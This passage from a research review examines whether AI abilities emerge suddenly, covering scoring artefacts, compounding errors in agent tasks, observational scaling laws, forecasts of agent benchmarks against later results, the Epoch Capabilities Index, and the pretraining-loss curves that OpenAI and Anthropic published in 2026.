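An abrupt change is therefore only one possible sign of emergence, and it is neither necessary nor sufficient. A computer program that works only once its last part is in place also improves suddenly, but nobody would call that emergence.

One of their candidate examples is a small network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, although nobody had shown it one. But a later study described this representation as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves. According to Berti and colleagues, researchers haven't tested most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list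 against the stricter definition.

There is some evidence of abrupt internal change. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary use, changed suddenly at the same point in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, also cites sudden changes in loss on single examples and in internal representations. But the review notes that behaviour and internal mechanisms can change in different ways, and that it is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in mechanism.

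### Where the two sides agree

The positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. In an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper itself makes the weaker claim that some reported abilities appear to be products of the analysis, and that others might be real.

Wei and colleagues had already raised the scoring problem in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought scoring didn't fully explain the sudden gains, and Wei later noted that the loss itself had a sharp bend on one task, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

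Both sides therefore accept that the way answers are scored creates some jumps, but neither has shown that it creates all of them. They still disagree about how much the remaining cases matter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, recommends checking whether a jump remains when the metric or prompt changes, whether it also appears when easy and hard questions are analyzed separately, and whether researchers can find a mechanism behind it.

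### Long agent tasks

An agent's task is often scored like a ten-token answer, because one bad step can ruin the result. If a task requires 50 correct steps in a row, an agent that gets 95% of steps right completes it 8% of the time. At 98% per step it completes the task 36% of the time, and at 99%, 61%. Raising single-step accuracy by four percentage points can therefore turn an agent that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds.

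*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns this calculation around and asks how long a task an agent can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps at which the agent still succeeds half the time is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

If every step must succeed and errors are independent, an agent that is 95% accurate per step has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 14 steps. That length rises to about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, roughly doubling each time the error rate halves. Progress that looks slow on short questions can therefore produce very fast growth in the length of tasks that agents can finish.

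The formula assumes that accuracy per step stays constant and that any error makes the whole task fail. Neither is true of real agents, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* acknowledges. Suppose an agent makes an error on 5% of steps but notices and fixes four out of five of those errors. Only 1% of steps then leave an uncorrected error, so the agent completes 61% of 50-step tasks instead of 8%, even though its accuracy per step is still 95%.

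Recovering from errors is therefore a separate ability that can produce its own jump, and tests of single steps don't measure it. In Qin and colleagues' comparison, post-trained models were about twice as likely as their base versions to make a valid new edit after a failed test. But some errors, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be repaired, and repairs use up steps and context.

Agents can also fail suddenly as tasks get harder. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) tested agents on a puzzle, on navigation and on linked tool calls, while varying how much they had to keep track of and how strongly the task's parts depended on each other. Success stayed high up to a point, then collapsed within a narrow range of difficulty. Stronger and weaker models collapsed at different points but showed the same pattern.

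The paper argues that accumulating errors would have caused a more gradual decline. That is true if accuracy per step changes little. But if a harder task lowers accuracy per step from 99.5% to 97%, success over 50 steps falls from 78% to 22%, so compounding can also produce a steep drop. The experiment also varied task difficulty rather than model scale, so it doesn't show that larger models gain agentic abilities suddenly.

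### Sudden gains during reinforcement learning

Sudden gains also occur during RL, with more training instead of a larger model. *RL Grokking Recipe* found long plateaus followed by abrupt improvement in both a Qwen and a Nemotron model.

A plateau like this can hide steady progress. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, and each round of RL doubles the odds of success. After 10 rounds it succeeds about 0.1% of the time, which would show up as zero on most tests. After 20 rounds it succeeds 51% of the time, and after 24 rounds 94%. The odds grew at the same rate throughout, but nearly all of the visible improvement came in the last few rounds.

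*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that something similar can happen when a simplified model trains on short and long problems together. The model masters the short problems first, and further practice on them strengthens skills that the long problems need. Success on the long problems still stays near zero for a long time, then rises quickly. The delay is longer when the long problems are much harder than the short ones, so adding problems of intermediate length should help. Because the underlying skills improve gradually in this case, a developer who measured them could anticipate the sudden gain.

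Some jumps don't require any change to the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that progress that looks continuous on benchmarks might show larger jumps if researchers included improvements in scaffolds and post-training. When Qin and colleagues changed only the format of the log, one base model went from solving almost none of the tasks to solving a third of them.

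## Statistical comparisons of released models

Training even a few models for an experiment is expensive, but developers have already released thousands, and researchers can compare those and pay only for testing. These comparisons cover a wide range of ability and can show which abilities tend to go together. However, released models differ in data, size, developer and date all at once, so it is hard to tell why those abilities go together.

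### Observational scaling laws

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found a way to analyze model families together even though they gain ability from compute at very different rates. They began with the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first sum, or component, captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three captured about 97%. All eight benchmarks had positive weights in the first component, so it works as a measure of general ability. The third component mainly reflected programming.

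Next, they fitted a line within each family:

S = θ · log₁₀ C + ν

S is a model's score on a component, C is its training compute, and θ and ν differ between families. For the first component, θ was 0.52 for Llama 2 and 0.13 for OPT, an older family from Meta. A tenfold increase in compute therefore raised Llama 2's score four times as much as it raised OPT's. The lines fitted well, with R² above 0.9, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because some families have only a few sizes, such as Llama 2 with three.

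The last step is to predict accuracy on a harder task from the components, using an S-shaped curve. To make the results easier to read, Ruan and colleagues converted each model's ability into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. On a word-unscrambling task, their curve gives 11% accuracy at 10²³ operations, 47% at 10²⁴ and 87% at 10²⁵.

This was one of four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones. The typical error was 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the task, compared with 11 to 35 points for predictions from compute alone. They also published predictions for future models, and 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, later followed the curves well. Some abilities may therefore have seemed to appear suddenly only because earlier studies tested so few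 models.

The same method can predict how much a prompting technique will help. For a model equivalent to 10²³ operations, the fitted curves give 7% on GSM8K with ordinary prompting and 19% when the model writes out its reasoning. At 10²⁴ operations, they give 18% and 64%. Prompting for reasoning helps a stronger base model much more, which is consistent with the elicitation account.

### Predicting agent scores from simpler tests

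Ruan and colleagues used this approach to predict scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of agent tasks. They fitted the curves to weaker models and held out the best ones, GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The typical error was about 1.5 percentage points on AgentBench and 6 on AgentBoard. These predictions are accurate, but they were tested on only three held-out results.

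HumanEval, the programming test, had the largest weight in both predictions. The other weights varied a lot:

| Simple benchmark | Weight for AgentBench | Weight for AgentBoard |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 2.63 | 3.36 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 2.34 | −0.10 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.42 | 2.28 |

Mathematical ability probably does not make agents worse at one collection of tasks and much better at the other. When scores on several tests rise together, a statistical fit can shift weight between them with little effect on its predictions. Programming is the only ability with a large weight in both fits, so the evidence for its importance is stronger, though still only a correlation.

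These models had all been post-trained before they were evaluated on the simple tests. The result therefore shows that chat models with good scores on simple tests are usually good agents, but not how much of either ability came from pretraining. The relationship also depends on which simple tests are used. In the APTBench study, for example, MMLU scores alone were a poor predictor of agent performance.

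### A forecast for the start of 2026

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) used similar methods to predict how well agents would do about a year later. The team came from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and MATS, a research training programme.

They compared six methods. Each started from either a model's training compute or its release date. Some predicted the benchmark score directly, and others first predicted a measure of general ability. That measure was either the first principal component or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The researchers tested the methods on 38 models by repeatedly fitting them to older models and predicting the best of the newer ones. The table gives the typical errors in percentage points:

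| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The forecasts use release date and Elo because nearly every leading model had a public rating. This method had the second-lowest error, but some of the test periods were only two months long, so the tests gave little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

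The agent forecasts treated low and high elicitation separately. Low elicitation meant a simple scaffold with two command shells and a file editor. High elicitation meant the best published result, often from a scaffold designed for the benchmark. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one.

The forecasts were for January 2026. Cybench consists of professional cybersecurity competition tasks, and RE-Bench tests machine learning research engineering on a scale where 1 is human expert level.

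| Benchmark | Forecast, low elicitation | Forecast, high elicitation | Result, simple scaffold | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 76.8% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | Unknown | Probably above 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | Unknown | 1.13 |

The best results for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which covers the period to the end of 2025. The result for a simple scaffold comes from a February 2026 test on SWE-bench's "Bash Only" leaderboard, where every model works in the same basic command-line loop. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) reports a top score of 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Willison (2026) points out in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that the AI companies didn't report these scores themselves.

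The forecast for the best agents on SWE-bench Verified was therefore 6 points too high, while the forecast for simple agents was 23 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a 33-point gap between the two, but the actual gap was about 4 points. A likely reason is that newer models had learned in post-training to do much of what elaborate scaffolds had done for older ones, such as planning and checking their work. The researchers had warned that models trained to reason at length might beat their predictions. The top model also ran at a high reasoning setting, which used extra computation not included in the simple-scaffold forecast.

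Simple agents continued to improve faster than forecast. Pimpale and colleagues expected them to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2028. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% with a similarly simple scaffold. But test conditions also affected scores. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, scores improved significantly in February 2026 after Epoch upgraded its scaffold and test environments and changed its token limits.

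On RE-Bench, the statistical forecast put expert-level performance around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents passed that level by the end of 2025, with a best score of 1.13, which was earlier than predicted but within the interval. The forecast assumed little elicitation, so better elicitation may explain part of the difference between it and this best result. Human forecasters, whose median prediction was 1.1, were much more accurate than the statistical method.

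The evidence on Cybench is less direct. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that scores rose faster in 2025 than a survey's combined forecast. In Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, a small version of that survey, eight forecasters answered this question, and their forecast was 70.3%. If the larger group expected a similar score, the best agents exceeded both of Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts.

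### The scores a compute budget can reach

In the two-step methods, release date worked better than compute, perhaps because it also reflects improvements in training methods. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They asked what score a model with a given amount of pretraining compute can reach using the post-training methods of its time, and whether that score rises from year to year.

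They used about 5,000 existing test results and more than 2,000 new ones, mostly for openly released models. Instead of the average score, they estimated a boundary that about 98% of post-trained models fall below:

q(C) = y₀ + L · σ(a + b · log₁₀ C)

Here C is the pretraining compute of the base model, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and the other four values are fitted to the data. The fitting method penalises the curve about 49 times as much for being a point too low as for being a point too high, so only about 2% of models score above it. The researchers didn't use the single best score, because a few unusual models could distort it.

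The table shows the estimated boundary for a base model trained with 10²⁴ operations:

| Benchmark | Attainable score | Change in the boundary over time |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 82.8% | Some |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 70.0% | Little |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 56.3% | Little |
| MATH, hardest level | 53.9% | Large |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 53.5% | Little |
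| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Little |

To measure the changes, Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the boundary to one period and tested it on the next. On the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models below the old boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, too many newer models scored above the old boundary. Models released up to March 2026 followed much the same pattern, and the MATH boundary rose mostly for base models trained with a lot of compute.

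This test of stability is fairly easy to pass. A flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 percentage points in the share of models below it, compared with 2.2 for the curve. On a stricter measure, which also counts how far scores are from the boundary, the curve's error was about 21% lower than the flat line's. Compute clearly helps to predict the best attainable score, but the boundary's stability doesn't mean that its position is precisely known.

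Base models already scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, but well below it on MATH and IFEval. As with Olmo 3, academic knowledge seems to come mostly from pretraining. The gap in mathematics could mean that post-training elicited an existing ability or taught a new one.

Between the earliest and latest dates in the data, the attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The rise on MMLU-Pro can be consistent with a stable boundary because newer models of the same size usually train on more text, and so use more compute. In mathematics, many small models also learn from solutions written by larger ones, and the estimates of the small models' compute exclude the compute used to train the larger models.

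### The Epoch Capabilities Index

These studies relied on models that had taken the same tests. Over several years that becomes difficult, because old models fail every question on new benchmarks and new models get nearly everything right on old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this with a method from educational testing, which the research group Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index:

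expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α · (C − D)))

In this formula, C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how steeply scores rise with ability. A program estimates all of these values together. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

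Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. As a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI has the steeper curve, so it separates models of similar ability better. The index's units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Since reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning, this suggests that post-training has added a lot. But pretraining changed over the same period, and comparing models with equal perplexity would help separate the two effects. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of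 a point on the index depends on modelling assumptions. Progress that is twice as fast on the index may not be twice as fast by a more practical measure.

The index tracks agentic ability well. Ho and colleagues found that it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. The typical single benchmark explained 62%, and SWE-bench Verified gave worse predictions than using no benchmark at all. *Messier* (2026) built a similar scale from a collection of agent test results, and its ranking of 74 models had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's.

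### What a common factor can and can't show

One number predicts many of a model's benchmark scores, which suggests a single underlying ability, but the strength of this common factor depends on which tests and models researchers include. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component captured about half of the variation in scores. Ruan and colleagues, who used fewer benchmarks and only base models, reported a figure of nearly 80%.

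Epoch describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

Release date alone can produce a strong correlation. Suppose scores on two unrelated benchmarks both rise over the years. If the release date accounts for a standard deviation of 20 points on each benchmark and independent differences account for 10, the correlation between them is

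20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8

Among models released within a few months of each other, the release date might account for only 5 points. The correlation would then be 5² / (5² + 10²) = 0.2, even though the abilities themselves had not changed. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason.

Differences between developers provide some evidence for separate abilities. After Epoch removed the common factor, the next component was highest for models that did well on agent tasks but poorly on vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, which apparently hadn't made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch considers this weak evidence for the contingent view, partly because the component was barely distinguishable from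 noise.

Experiments that change the training of one model can test the two explanations more directly. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning carried over to some subjects but not others, which is somewhere between what the two explanations predict.

Developers may also train specifically for benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that this can make the index overestimate some models. A company that trains its model for 20 benchmarks will raise all 20 scores, which strengthens the common factor even if the model gets no better at anything else.

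Zhang and colleagues tested whether developers had trained models on problems from the 2025 AIME. If they had, models released after the exam should do better on it than their scores on an older test, MATH-500, would predict. Among 90 models, the newer ones did slightly better than predicted, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.15). This check can't detect training that raises both scores equally, such as practice on large numbers of similar competition problems.

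The large number of models makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Many models on public leaderboards are fine-tuned versions of the same few base models. If 1,000 models came from ten base models, a curve relating compute to scores would be fitted to only ten amounts of compute. Developers also train on text written by other companies' models, so an advance at one company can raise scores across several model families.

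Testing predictions on new models doesn't fully solve this problem if the new models are closely related to the old ones. In one of their main tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to a group that included the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicted the scores of a group that included the larger ones. A harder test would leave out every model from one developer, along with any model trained on those models' outputs, and predict the agent scores of the excluded models using curves fitted to the rest.

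## Pretraining loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Epoch's index began to rise faster once reasoning models appeared, but benchmark scores can't show how much of the acceleration came from better base models. Researchers need the leading models' pretraining loss to work that out, and AI companies had kept it secret. OpenAI published its figures on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic replied with its own curve on 4 December.

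### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's case for using loss is based on the idea that compression produces intelligence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. If so, the base model's loss should be a better measure of progress than benchmarks, which soon become too easy for models.

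The data cover 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training, according to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. A log-perplexity, or loss, of L means that the correct token typically had a probability of e^−L. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German trade article, lists the values that Pachocki links to new abilities. The table converts them into perplexity and probability:

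| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Linked abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Useful written reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | above 45% | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Major results on open mathematical problems |

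The small differences in loss compound over a stretch of text. When the loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76, a typical 20-token line of this code becomes about 20 times as probable (e^(20 · 0.15) ≈ 20).

Because the code is private, the training data is unlikely to include copies of it from the public web. But the test set contains only one kind of text and, as OpenAI acknowledges, is small. Lourie and colleagues found that changing the test text could reverse which training data looked better.

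### Matching abilities to loss values

The best evidence for Pachocki's link between loss and ability is a single change of model. KIberblick reports that soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in the same Slack thread. The timing suggests that the new base model mattered, but a new model usually comes with new post-training too. A cleaner test would apply identical reinforcement learning to the old and new base models, as Shen and colleagues did with their chess models.

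The other rows of the table match abilities to loss values after the fact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objecting that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Over the same four years, OpenAI also changed its models' size, training data, post-training and tools. With 13 models and no controls, the data can show that loss and ability improved over the same period, but not how much of the improvement in ability the lower loss caused.

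Pachocki expects further abilities that will change the field to appear between a loss of 0.70 and 0.68, where the correct token would typically have a probability of about one half. Pachocki doesn't know which abilities these will be, and perhaps nobody is testing for them yet. This makes the forecast hard to refute, because almost any impressive result from such a model would seem to confirm it. Researchers could make it testable by choosing tasks that models at a loss of 0.76 fail and recording the loss at which later models start to succeed.

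It is also unclear how much progress a drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would be. Code is never perfectly predictable, so the loss can't reach zero, and nobody knows the lowest value it could reach. The drop would be 44% of the remaining possible improvement if that value is 0.60, but only 15% if it is 0.30.

### The faster fall in 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take OpenAI about five months at the later rate, compared with about three years at the earlier one.

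The second line is based on only a few models. According to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR has since estimated the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

Any acceleration is surprising, because scaling laws predict diminishing returns. In the formula fitted to C4 web pages, each hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than half as much as the one before. If compute grows at a steady rate, the loss should therefore fall more and more slowly. If it falls faster instead, something must have changed, such as the growth rate of compute, the training methods, the data or how the loss is measured.

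#### Changes in measurement

Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a piece of code into 1,000 tokens, and GPT-4's total loss on it is 910, or 0.91 per token. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 950 tokens, a model that predicts it equally well will have a loss of 0.96 per token. A newer model could therefore predict the code much better and still show no improvement in loss per token.

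An uncorrected change of tokenizer could therefore explain part of the flat stretch after GPT-4, but it can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again, to one with shorter tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. The small test set makes tiny differences between models unreliable, but sampling error alone is unlikely to produce a fall as large as 0.15.

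#### A backlog of improvements

A simpler explanation is that several years of pretraining work reached OpenAI's models at about the same time. The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Don't Worry About the Vase infers that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. If the company's researchers were finding better pretraining methods all along but its main models didn't use them, the loss would fall suddenly once those models adopted the methods.

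GPT-4.5 gives this idea some support. It was a larger model, released in February 2025, with a loss of about 0.876. OpenAI then went back to base models with a loss of around 0.90, and GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5. So OpenAI could train a base model with a lower loss well before its main models reached that level.

But a backlog probably doesn't explain all of the acceleration. The lowest loss OpenAI had reached fell from 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.876 in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It then fell to about 0.76 by November 2026 at the latest, or about 0.07 a year. Even by this measure, the decline became nearly four times as fast, although some of the backlog may have existed only in research that no released model used. The next few models should help settle the question, because the faster decline won't last if it came from a backlog.

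#### More compute or better methods

Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. The current chart uses dates, so readers can't tell whether a company spent ten times as much on training or found a better method.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. A METR employee, speaking personally, also said that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Neither said how much compute OpenAI used for the models in its chart.

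### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who had led the 2020 study of scaling laws, wrote the company's reply. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) publishes Anthropic's loss curve for the first time. The curve runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model has a much lower loss than the earlier ones and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, on the company's own capability index.

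The two charts don't show which company's base models predict better, because each company tests on its own data. Repetitive code with long, descriptive names is easier to predict than terse code, so the same model could have a loss of 0.8 on one company's files and 1.0 on the other's. The tokenizers may also differ. Kaplan says only the slopes are comparable, and even those depend partly on the text.

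According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

Before either company published its curve, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* noted that OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. It asked whether both companies had gained from large-scale reinforcement learning (RL), with Anthropic getting there later. That may be right, but Anthropic's base models were improving at the same time, so both RL and better base models could have contributed to its faster gains.

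### GPT-4o and o3

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, for example to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The main objection is that it misses what RL adds. The next table gives OpenAI's loss figures beside scores on Anthropic's capability index, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news article:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
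|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. If Anthropic's index behaves like Epoch's, that gap is more than a year of progress at the frontier. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores below both o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller gain of the same kind, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal losses.

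GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. At roughly that rate, the tiny difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would account for less than one of the 22 points. Even this may be an overestimate, since GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o and probably had better post-training too.

RL can't change these loss figures, because they describe the base model. The comparison shows that 22 points can come from everything that follows pretraining, including fine-tuning, RL and the long reasoning that o3 writes before it answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of the gain to RL. That is probably right, but the two scores don't show how much of the gain came from RL.

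Researchers also can't tell from the scores whether RL elicited abilities that GPT-4o's base model already had or combined its skills in new ways. To find out, they would need to give the base model hundreds or thousands of attempts at the tasks that o3 solves, which only OpenAI can do.

Kaplan also objects to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, because a company could make its loss look worse without making its models weaker. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, but the model could still be very capable. Kaplan warns that the proposed limits would also push companies towards more RL, which Kaplan considers riskier.

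### Open-weight models with equal perplexity

Ivanov's post also estimates how fast models improve when their loss stays the same. The sample consists of 19 reasoning models with openly available weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Because anyone can run these models, Ivanov could measure all their base versions on the same text, which neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's chart allows. All of the text was newer than the models' training data, and Ivanov adjusted the results for differences between tokenizers. A simple formula then predicted each finished model's score on Epoch's index:

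score = a + b · (log-perplexity of the base model) + c · (release date)

The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The estimate of c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. If two models have equally good base versions, the one released a year later should therefore score about 7 points higher. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The estimate of c is 52% of that rate, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

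One of Ord's objections to OpenAI's chart is that recent models train more on code and so have an unfair advantage on a test made of code. Ivanov's data can be used to test this objection because they include separate perplexity measurements for code, web text and a mixture of other material. The three measures agreed closely, and the choice between them hardly changed the result.

The release date stands in for everything that changed over those 18 months, including better RL, mid-training on agent data, imitation of stronger models and practice for particular benchmarks. The 52% and 48% shares therefore can't be read as the contributions of post-training and pretraining. Sun and colleagues found that the choice of mid-training data alone could greatly improve a model's use of tools. If perplexity is an imprecise measure of a base model's quality, the date's share will also include some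 of the benefit of better pretraining.

The sample probably leaves out the largest single gain from post-training. All 19 models had already learned to reason at length, so the data doesn't include the step from an ordinary chat model to a reasoning model. OpenAI took that step between GPT-4o and o3 and gained 22 points in 11 months, more than three times the rate Ivanov estimates.

Nineteen models are also very few for a formula to separate the effects of two things that tend to improve together. When Ivanov used only models from one developer, the estimate changed more, though 52% stayed within the margin of error. The large model DeepSeek V4 Pro is missing because it didn't fit on the available machine. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models like OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

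### Loss and the use of output tokens

OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in early 2026. If a lower loss makes models more capable, their abilities should have started to improve faster then too, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's capability index shows a break at that point. Techkoll summarises an explanation that three METR researchers suggested in a research note on 5 December. METR's research notes get less review than its reports and don't necessarily represent the organisation's view.

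The researchers propose that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Loss doesn't capture this because it is measured on text that someone else wrote, while a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens of its own before it answers. Both capability indices allow models to use output tokens flexibly, so a model can score higher by predicting better or by using its own reasoning better.

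On this account, the main source of OpenAI's progress shifted from better use of output tokens to a lower loss. Suppose its models gained 14 points in 2025, 12 from output tokens and 2 from the lower loss, and another 14 in 2026, 2 from output tokens and 12 from the lower loss. The index would rise in a straight line even though the loss curve bent sharply.

Separate evidence suggests that loss mainly reflects what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects results in which base models' perplexity correlates strongly with how well their fine-tuned versions do when they have to answer directly. That fits the comparison of GPT-4o and o3, which had nearly equal loss even though o3, which reasons at length, scored much higher.

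The hypothesis requires a coincidence, because gains from output tokens must have slowed at about the time gains from pretraining sped up. That could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and compute from work on output tokens to pretraining. Alternatively, the fall in loss on OpenAI's code may overstate how much its base models improved in general, or the indices may be too noisy to show a recent change.

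METR or OpenAI could test the hypothesis by running the same models with different limits on output tokens. If it is right, scores with a very low limit should have stayed nearly flat until early 2026 and then risen sharply, as the loss curve suggests, while scores with a high limit should have risen steadily throughout.
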